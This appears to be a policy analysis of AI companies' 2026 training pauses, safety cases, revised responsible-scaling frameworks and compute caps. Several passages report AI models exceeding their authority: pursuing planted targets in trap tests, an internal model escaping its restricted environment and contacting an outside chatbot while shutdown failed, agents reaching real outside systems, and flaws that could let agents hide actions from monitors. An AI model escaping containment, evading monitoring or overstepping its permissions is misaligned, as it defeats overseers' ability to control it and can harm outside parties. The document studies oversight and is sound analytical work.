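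Some of the new safeguards were aimed at malicious users. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the odds that at least one of eight would succeed would be slightly better than even. OpenAI therefore has other safeguards, including automated filters and stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky. It also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

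Other safeguards were meant to stop the model from acting against instructions on its own. OpenAI simulated the test that had preceded the Hugging Face break-in, placing tempting targets around very hard or impossible tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of trials. Astra never did, though a model that recognised the trap would also leave them alone. OpenAI also added monitoring to the public version that can halt a task when the model appears to exceed its authority, and warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

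OpenAI judged for itself that these measures were sufficient. It restarted its largest run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental ones. Astra was on the market by 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) wrote *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That was at most five weeks after the company first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level.

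### OpenAI's September halt

On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August the company had expected staff to pause a run within half an hour of a serious alert unless they could show the alert was false.

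OpenAI announced a wider halt on 25 September, which The Korea Herald covered in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). The company suspended training, evaluations and all tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the public API were unaffected, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) from the Chinese news site Qianlong. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones and did not rule out further temporary pauses.

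Work would resume once OpenAI had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing, except on the affected model. OpenAI decided to abandon that model's training run and start a new one with additional alignment training, even though the old run had already penalised attempts to escape. The company could not recover the computing it had spent on the old run, but the decision was prudent because repairing the environment would not have changed whatever the model had learned.

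To check its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. The halt had lasted between 6 and 11 days, depending on how soon after the incident it began. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), so for 22 days anyone relying on its announcements would have believed that training was still suspended.

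Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have confirmed that it met the conditions for resuming, though this does not show that it restarted too early. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training restarted.

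### Safety cases as a condition for training

Three days after announcing the halt, OpenAI published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, under which a developer would have to document the safety of any frontier run of reinforcement learning in a structured way before going on with it. At its best, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, and OpenAI mentions aviation and nuclear power. The idea of applying them to AI development as well as deployment predates the 2026 incidents and appears in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

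In an invented example, a developer makes a safety case that a training run is unlikely to harm anyone outside the company. It estimates a 20% chance that the model will try to leave its environment, a 5% chance that the environment will fail to hold it, and a 10% chance that the monitoring will then fail to stop it in time. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 1,000, but only if the failures are unrelated. A model skilled enough to get out may also be skilled at avoiding the monitors, and if that raised the chance of the monitoring failing to 50%, the risk would be 1 in 200. A good safety case would have to defend the assumption that the failures are unrelated as well as the three estimates.

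To guard against this kind of mistake, OpenAI's guidelines have a colleague write a dissenting report once a team has written its safety case. The report looks for holes and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. These details come from *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on a Chinese financial news site. The guidelines also call for immutable records of what agents did during training, and for a plan to pause every related run if someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case.

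Threshold promises work poorly when a developer cannot tell whether a model is dangerous. Under a safety-case rule, that uncertainty would count against continuing, because the team must argue for safety before it can train. The veto also helps, because one doubtful executive can stop a run without persuading the others.

The guidelines are weaker on independent review. The reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI. An internal oversight body, such as its Safety and Security Committee, would have access to the safety case, but the public would not necessarily see it. OpenAI does want the findings of serious incident investigations to be public, but those investigations happen after something has gone wrong.

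Bu reports that training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. This rule alone would not have stopped the model in September, because somebody acknowledged the alert within three minutes and the model kept running. A better rule would stop the run unless staff had resolved the alert by the deadline.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. For now the guidelines are a proposed commitment that OpenAI remains free to revise.

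### Anthropic's delayed start

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August halt, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. On 30 November, in the essay that introduced the 14-day waiting period, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

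Amodei said that neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. "We undertook it proactively," he wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious, but it suggests that Anthropic had a lot of repair work to do, whatever prompted the delay.

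Anthropic had incidents of its own. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which its models had reached real outside systems. Qianlong reported in September that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and pausing non-essential training. The shift towards security had thus begun months before the November delay, after events that plainly called for it, though Amodei may well be right that no particular event caused the delay itself.

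Unlike OpenAI's halts, this delay came before the training run had started. Anthropic had no half-trained model to leave idle and could use the chips for other work in the meantime. The delay also covers only pre-training, not the later stages. It is still the longest of the three, and Anthropic chose it without a new emergency prompting it.

The financial cost is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had dipped below the offer price of $83 in the week before the essay. On the morning of the announcement they were up about 8%, at $98.85. One morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not expect a six-week delay to do the company severe harm.

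### Which of these kept a written promise

OpenAI's slowdown on Astra is the strongest candidate for a training pause that a company has carried out. The company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The rule predated the slowdown, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, had praised an early version of the framework for setting separate thresholds for deployment and further training. OpenAI also acted when it only suspected that Astra was at the Critical level, though it could have used the uncertainty as a reason to continue.

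The framework had influenced OpenAI's behaviour before. In June, the company tightened its controls as its models approached the highest threshold for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

OpenAI's August halt partly fulfilled an earlier commitment and was partly an improvised response to something that commitment didn't cover. The measures that followed the Hugging Face incident were mostly a new decision, because the framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and the finding about Astra concerned a model that had not been involved in the incident. OpenAI admitted that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and began rewriting the framework.

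The September halt was also mostly a new decision. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity when they could not dismiss a serious alert. Stopping only the affected run would have satisfied that instruction, but OpenAI suspended training across its most capable models. Arguably, the framework already required this for any model at the Critical level, since a failed shutdown is good evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. But OpenAI linked the halt to the incident, and no earlier text had specified that an escape would stop all such training.

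Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a higher standard that the company had adopted voluntarily, but it may overlap with a delay that Anthropic's policy could have required. The written policy contains a narrow duty to delay, and one trigger is a plausible doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

When a company pauses because it promised to, outsiders have some reason to expect the same response to the same trigger. A voluntary pause is a weaker guide to what the company will do next time, because it depends on who is in charge and how they weigh the danger at the time. Two of these companies' decisions went further than their written rules required, which speaks well of the people who made them but doesn't entitle anyone to expect the same again.

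### Ordinary delays or affordable restraint

A sceptic can explain all three episodes as ordinary business practice rather than restraint. Manufacturers stop production lines after accidents, and software companies postpone launches to fix security holes. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and in the following months OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any firm in that position would have had to repair its research systems, if only to avoid lawsuits. Both halts ended once the repairs were done, and the company never stopped selling its products. "But neither is stopping", Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI had said from the outset that it would eventually release Astra.

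OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reported that Astra's popularity had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, just as its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Slowing training frees chips for paying customers, so a company short of chips has a commercial reason to slow it. The shortage may not have influenced the September halt, but it makes the halt weaker evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety.

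The opposing view is that the sceptic's comparison still shows that a developer can slow down when its rivals don't. OpenAI slowed down in August, although developers often argue that they can't because their rivals won't. Altman wrote that the company would "act unilaterally in the meantime" while the field worked towards shared standards. OpenAI then launched a model so popular that the company ran out of capacity. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as an emergency repair. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Both accepted that disadvantage.

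How far a developer falls behind by pausing can be estimated roughly. Suppose a rival's effective compute grows ninefold a year, the ordinary pace in Anthropic's example. It would grow about 9% during a two-week pause and about 29% in six weeks, and it would triple in six months. If AI assistance had doubled the rival's pace, the six-week gain would be 66%. These figures exaggerate the loss, because a developer that pauses one kind of training can continue other research and may also learn from what its rivals publish. A company near the front can clearly withstand a pause of a few weeks. A half-year pause looks much riskier on this estimate, especially for a company that has fallen behind.

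The sceptic is right about what kind of pauses these were, but they are still evidence that a leading developer can stop for long enough to make repairs and still compete. None of them required a company to keep a valuable model idle after it knew how to fix the immediate problem. A promise to pause might require that if nobody could establish that the model was aligned. When OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it held back a finished model rather than halting training. Anthropic could provide a more demanding test in January, when it must either begin pre-training or extend its delay with less obvious work left to do.

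## How companies have rewritten their pause promises

In 2023, Anthropic's written policy committed the company to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, and the current version does little to constrain the company's decision in January about whether to begin its next training run. OpenAI has rewritten its framework once and promised to rewrite it again, and Google has added an exception to its own.

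Some revisions are justified, but four questions help identify those that deserve suspicion. Did the company give public notice? Did it name the weakened clause in its change log? Did it offer a reason that outsiders can assess? How soon would the old clause have constrained it? A revision is *quiet* to the extent that the answers to the first three questions are no. A quiet revision matters more if the old clause would soon have constrained the company, though a company can also time a fully public revision to suit itself.

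### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required a pause if the protections for the next level were not ready. The exception was an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state but not an ordinary commercial rival, was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments.

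The second version, in October 2024, kept the pause but gave Anthropic more room to decide when it applied. The company would now make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. The new version also replaced detailed lists of safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. Both changes have merit, because fixed tests go out of date and a company can complete every item on a list without making anything safer. But they made a breach harder to prove, because it is much easier for an outsider to check whether a company ran a named test than to judge whether its argument was good enough.

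A footnote, which Anthropic kept in its 2025 versions, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

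In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. The commitment had ensured that the tests would exist before they were needed. Anthropic disclosed the removal in the change log at the back of the policy, explaining that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels. But on its public updates page, it described the new version as "minor updates", listed three additions and did not mention the removal.

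Anthropic next made a small change to its ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. The standard had always excluded theft by the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025 the company also excluded other sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons advice came from large numbers of users with unguarded access, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the standard as it stood on 13 May. If it would not have, the old wording gave it a reason to hold the model back.

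The central promise remained through all these changes. Both 2025 versions open by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

### What version 3 removed and kept

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that sentence and the duty behind it. Anthropic says the earlier policy required it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

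What Anthropic recommends for all developers can be much stricter than what it plans to do itself. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a new biological weapon, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal them. It expects this to require security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. In 2024, Anthropic treated a gap between the protection a model needed and what it had as grounds for a pause. The company now discloses the gap in a risk report and explains why it is going ahead.

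Anthropic also raised its capability threshold for AI research. Its 2025 policy set the threshold at models that could fully automate entry-level research work. Two weeks after admitting that this was hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6, the company adopted the present threshold, which requires either a model that could replace the entire research staff or a dramatic acceleration of progress. The old threshold called for a report like the one Anthropic was already publishing voluntarily, so the change did not help the company avoid a pause, but it did remove an early warning.

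Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause is in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model above the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must also delay if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections are worse. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay.

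Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to cross the threshold. Anthropic must match its rivals before going on if both are careful, but if one is careless, it has no duty to delay, however dangerous its own model is. A close race with one careless competitor is probably the most dangerous of these situations, and Anthropic considers something like it "likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

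The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2024, Anthropic had to point to a reckless rival to be released from its duty. Since February, the duty has applied only when Anthropic has evidence about its rivals, and the company admits that in many cases "we will not have enough information". The clause about a lead also requires clear evidence to start a delay, but Anthropic can end the delay once it no longer believes the lead is significant.

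Version 3 also added safeguards against abuse of the new freedom. When the behaviour of other developers is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the risk report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as approval from the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors and what it did to seek regulation. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause in circumstances the appendix did not cover, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

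### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The first real use of the new policy concerned its threshold for the pace of AI research. Anthropic narrowed this threshold on 8 July 2026 so that a steady overall pace would no longer count, however much AI contributed to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low at that date.

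According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. In the policy's example, a factor of 2 means an 81-fold rise in effective compute over a year, and 1.97 means a 76-fold rise. No existing measurement can reliably tell these apart. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold, but the gap was so small that the answer could easily depend on the definition used.

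On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the company told investors it had met the most important threshold in its policy without giving the public comparable notice.

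The policy requires four main pieces of work from Anthropic at this threshold. Anthropic must carry out ambitious security research. It must record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It must assess its models' alignment systematically, using interpretability and adversarial tests. It must also become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic had reported in April that the security projects were already under way.

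Outside review also becomes compulsory for any risk report that covers a model above the threshold and has redactions serious enough to stop readers from judging it. The next report is due by February 2027. Such a review may be limited in what it can reveal. METR freely published its disagreement with Anthropic, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

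The list does not include a pause. The duty to delay covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it might apply, but only if the company also has clear evidence of a lead. In the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding. By the time Amodei disclosed the training delay on 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) was also reporting a pause in general releases, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic has not tied either step to the appendix, and version 3.4 was still the current policy when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

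### OpenAI's two frameworks and a promised third

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), based its limits on how dangerous a model remained with its safeguards in place. The second version, from April 2025, based them on what the model could do, followed by a judgment of whether its safeguards were sufficient. The table compares the main clauses of the two versions.

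| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the model scores "medium" or below with safeguards on | At High capability, only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Further development | Only if the model scores "high" or below with safeguards on | At Critical capability, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Critical level for biology and chemistry | Helps anyone make a known weapon, helps an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or automates the whole process | Helps an expert make a highly dangerous new weapon, or automates the whole process |
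| Critical level for cyberattacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across all software, or devises and executes new attacks on hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and executes new attacks on hardened targets |
| Critical level for AI research | Conducts research fully autonomously, for example by finding a twofold efficiency gain | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a generation's progress in a fifth of the time for several months |
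| Self-replication | Critical if the model can survive and copy itself profitably | A subject for further study, with no halt |

Most of these changes loosened the promise. In 2023, a model that could guide anyone through making a known chemical weapon would have been rated Critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the danger before developing it further. Under the 2025 text, the same model is rated High, which requires security measures during development but not a halt. The research threshold also moved a long way. A model that tripled the pace of progress would be well past Anthropic's threshold but below OpenAI's fivefold measure.

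OpenAI changed the cyber clause in the opposite direction, replacing the narrower 2023 wording, "all software projects", with "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra's attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system fit the new wording far better. OpenAI might have reached the same verdict through the part about new attacks, which it left almost unchanged, but the 2023 wording would have given it more room to argue otherwise.

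The rule on development is weaker than it looks, because the table of thresholds lets a halt end once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, even if they are not yet in place. Elsewhere the framework requires the safeguards to work during development, which is the better reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that the company had not yet specified its responses at the Critical level. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to how the company chooses the dangers its promise covers. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, so a threat nobody knows how to measure falls outside the promise.

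The 2025 framework also introduced an escape clause. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but the last one still allows a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI's usual safeguards scored 90 for protection and the rival's scored 40, a reduction to 41 would satisfy it, and only the judgement about overall risk could rule that out.

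In August 2026 OpenAI announced a further rewrite of its Preparedness Framework but gave no date for it. It wanted the new text to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. It published guidelines on safety cases in September, and on 18 November *Managing frontier AI risk* described its protections from research to release. No finished replacement for the framework is known to have appeared by early December. Until one does, the 2025 text, with its escape clause, remains the company's main written promise.

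### Google DeepMind's recommendations

Google DeepMind never made as firm a promise. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, covered the case where a model reached a warning level before protections were ready. The company would then either pause further deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to make sure the model did not become dangerous without those protections. The second option already allowed the company to avoid pausing.

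In February 2025 Google presented its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This exception is vaguer than OpenAI's. Google does not have to identify a reckless rival, announce that it is relying on the exception, or keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. The September 2025 version extended the framework to harmful manipulation and some internal deployments, but still left Google free to do less about the dangers it covered.

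### Which revisions were quiet

| Revision | What became weaker | Did the company disclose it? | Stated reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Self-replication no longer triggers safeguards automatically | Yes | The early threshold was a placeholder | No model near the threshold, by its own account |
| Google, February 2025 | Protocols may depend on rivals | In the framework itself | Protection works only if others provide it too | Before it had reported any model at a critical level |
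| Anthropic, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | In the policy's log, but not on the updates page | Abilities do not arrive in levels | Two months before the first ASL-3 model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Fewer dangers trigger a halt | Yes, for the changes of category | More experience and faster releases | Three months before its first High model in biology |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Yes | Few employees could steal a model | Eight days before the standard applied |
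| Anthropic, February 2026 | No unconditional pause | Yes | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Two weeks after it struggled to rule out a threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Steady overall progress does not count | Yes | The aim is to detect runaway acceleration | One week before a plausible crossing |

The table omits OpenAI's August 2026 announcement because there is no new text to compare yet. OpenAI gave notice before rewriting anything, which is an advantage over every change listed.

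Only the March 2025 revision was clearly made quietly, and even then a careful reader could find the change at the back of the policy. Anthropic documents its changes well. It publishes marked-up copies of most versions, and its critics often rely on them. The timing shown in the last column is more troubling, because most of the changes came shortly before the old wording might have hurt the company. That is also when a company studies a threshold most closely, so an outsider can't tell whether it changed the wording because of what it learned or to avoid the consequences.

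A notice period would help. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can make changes without warning. With a 90-day wait, the insider exclusion of May 2025 would have begun in August, after the release of Claude Opus 4, and the definition of July 2026 would have begun in October. Anthropic would have had to judge both cases by the old wording or publicly admit that it was making an exception.

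### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic defends version 3 by claiming that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one stops to install safeguards while others carry on without them, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. OpenAI has since argued similarly that a laboratory holding back on its own can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

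The argument starts from the premise that one company pausing alone does not slow the field. This is mostly true over a few weeks, but less so when the leader pauses, because followers learn from what a leader publishes and sells. Even if rivals keep exactly the same pace, it follows only that a pause achieves less than one might hope, not that it does harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 18.5%. If one stops for good and the others change nothing, that chance falls to 14.3%. The pause would make the world less safe only if the risk from each remaining developer rose above 6.6%. If the developer that stopped had posed only a 2% risk, the threshold would be 5.6%. The argument that pausing makes the world less safe is therefore stronger for a developer that is safer than its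 rivals, but it still requires some reason why their risk would rise.

The second premise, that *the least careful developers then set the pace*, might supply one. But when a leader stops, the next most capable company takes its place, and that company isn't necessarily the least careful. When OpenAI halted some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic was among the companies that continued. A pause by one company could also ease the pressure on the rest, since a company has less reason to cut corners for fear of losing a race once its main rival has stopped. The premise is most convincing when the careful companies are few and all likely to stop together, because they would then leave the frontier to developers with no comparable rules.

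The argument therefore depends heavily on its last premise, that *the company that pauses loses its influence*. A developer without a frontier model may earn less, lose researchers, and have fewer advanced systems to study. If its safety research would have made everyone's models safer, losing that research could raise the risk elsewhere. These are serious concerns about a pause of a year or more. They are much weaker for a pause of a few weeks, which the events of 2026 suggest a leading company can withstand, and during which it can keep studying the models it already has. Giving up revenue to pause might even increase the company's influence, because governments hear many warnings from AI companies that keep building, and a company that gave up revenue over a danger would be harder to dismiss.

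Another problem is that any developer that believes it is more careful than the others can make the same argument, and most developers probably believe this about themselves. If they all accept the argument, none of them will stop, and they will create the race that each cites as its reason for continuing.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument supports an exception for cases where a reckless rival exists, which Anthropic's 2024 policy already included. It doesn't justify dropping the duty to pause whenever the company lacks evidence about its rivals, because that lack of evidence doesn't show they are reckless. A better version 3 would have kept the promise to pause as the default and let the board and the Trust suspend it, with published reasons, when they could name the developer that made a pause pointless.

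Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite but stressed that he spoke for himself. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people. Those commitments had given the impression that Anthropic could not back out of them, but he thought this was always mistaken, because the company could revise its policy at any time and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

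The texts support him from October 2024 onward, when the footnote about rivals appeared, but much less for 2023, when the exception covered a rogue state on the brink of causing a global catastrophe. Critics replied that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on other companies all along, it could have written that down. They also said that moving from an unconditional promise to a conditional one is a drastic change.

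Defenders of the rewrite have a stronger argument about politics. The early policies were written in the hope that other companies would copy them and governments would then make them compulsory, so that no developer would have to pause alone. That happened only in part. GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, but support for slowing AI down when safety requires it fell well short of what the policies' supporters had hoped. Some critics draw the opposite lesson. They think safety advocates spent years refining voluntary thresholds when they should have been pressing for liability, licensing and limits on data centres, which would have bound every developer whether or not it had made a promise.

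## Caps on computing power and on capability

A developer that accepts a cap agrees to stay below a fixed limit on computing power or capability, whether or not anyone has shown that exceeding it would do harm. By contrast, a promise to pause when a model becomes dangerous requires someone to judge the danger, usually the company that built the model.

Caps can apply to four quantities. A cap on a single training run limits the computing operations that go into one model. A cap on total hardware limits the chips a company owns or rents, whatever it does with them. A cap on research share limits the fraction of its chips a company uses to make models more capable, but not the total number. A capability cap limits how well a model may score on tests, regardless of the computing used. A company that keeps every training run small could still run thousands of experiments and build a model that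 far exceeds the intended level of ability.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A language model has *N* parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, and learns from *D* tokens of text in pre-training. A standard estimate of the operations needed is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*.

Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working back through the network to find how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* then counts only those.

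Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶, operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time would take roughly 29,000 chips. The developer can calculate this before training starts, whereas under a capability threshold it may learn that it has crossed the limit only after the model exists.

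The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, where the computation required depends on the number and length of the model's attempts at each task. A cap also needs to define a training run. Otherwise a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, save the weights, and call the rest of the training a new run. A carefully written cap would count every operation that contributed to the final weights, including those any other model used to generate training data.

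Even that would miss the experiments companies run to find out which training recipes work best. The big companies spend a lot of their computing on these experiments, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI's rivals had better recipes.

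A cap on a developer's total hardware limits experiments as well as training, but it also limits sales, because it includes the chips that serve customers. It would have to include rented chips too, because there are plenty to rent and a developer could otherwise use them to get around the cap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

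### Why a fixed cap weakens

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, which is how Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale and uses it to estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. After two years at that rate, a developer obeying a cap of 10²⁶ operations could match the capability of a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations when the cap was set, 36 times the limit.

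To hold capability still, the cap has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency grows by a factor *r* each year, a cap that starts at *C*₀ must after *t* years have fallen to

*C*₀ / *r*^*t*.

At sixfold a year, the cap falls by about 14% every month. The table starts from 10²⁶ operations and compares three rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | The cap must halve every | Cap after two years | Chips that reach it in 100 days |
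|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 36-fold | 2.3 months | 7.7 × 10²² | 22 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate, which is an older estimate. If the pace doubles, the sixfold rate becomes 36-fold (6 × 6). METR found nearly a doubling at Anthropic, but in overall progress rather than in efficiency alone, so the bottom row is a warning rather than a forecast.

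The last column is the most worrying, because few organisations can assemble 29,000 chips but many could find 800. As the cap falls, whoever enforces it has to watch more and smaller groups of chips, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that monitoring must expand over time or start out large. Hardware also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year on the paper's figures. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that cuts the price of a given capability about 60-fold in two years, from $100 million to under $2 million.

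These figures may exaggerate the problem, because some improvements work much better in large runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research on the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer that language models use today. The switch reduced the computing needed by a factor of 6 for runs of about 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 28 at 10¹⁷. For the larger scale of the original 2017 Transformer, the researchers extrapolated a factor of 91. Part of the measured sixfold yearly gain may also depend on runs getting bigger. If so, the gain would shrink under a cap, though nobody has established by how much.

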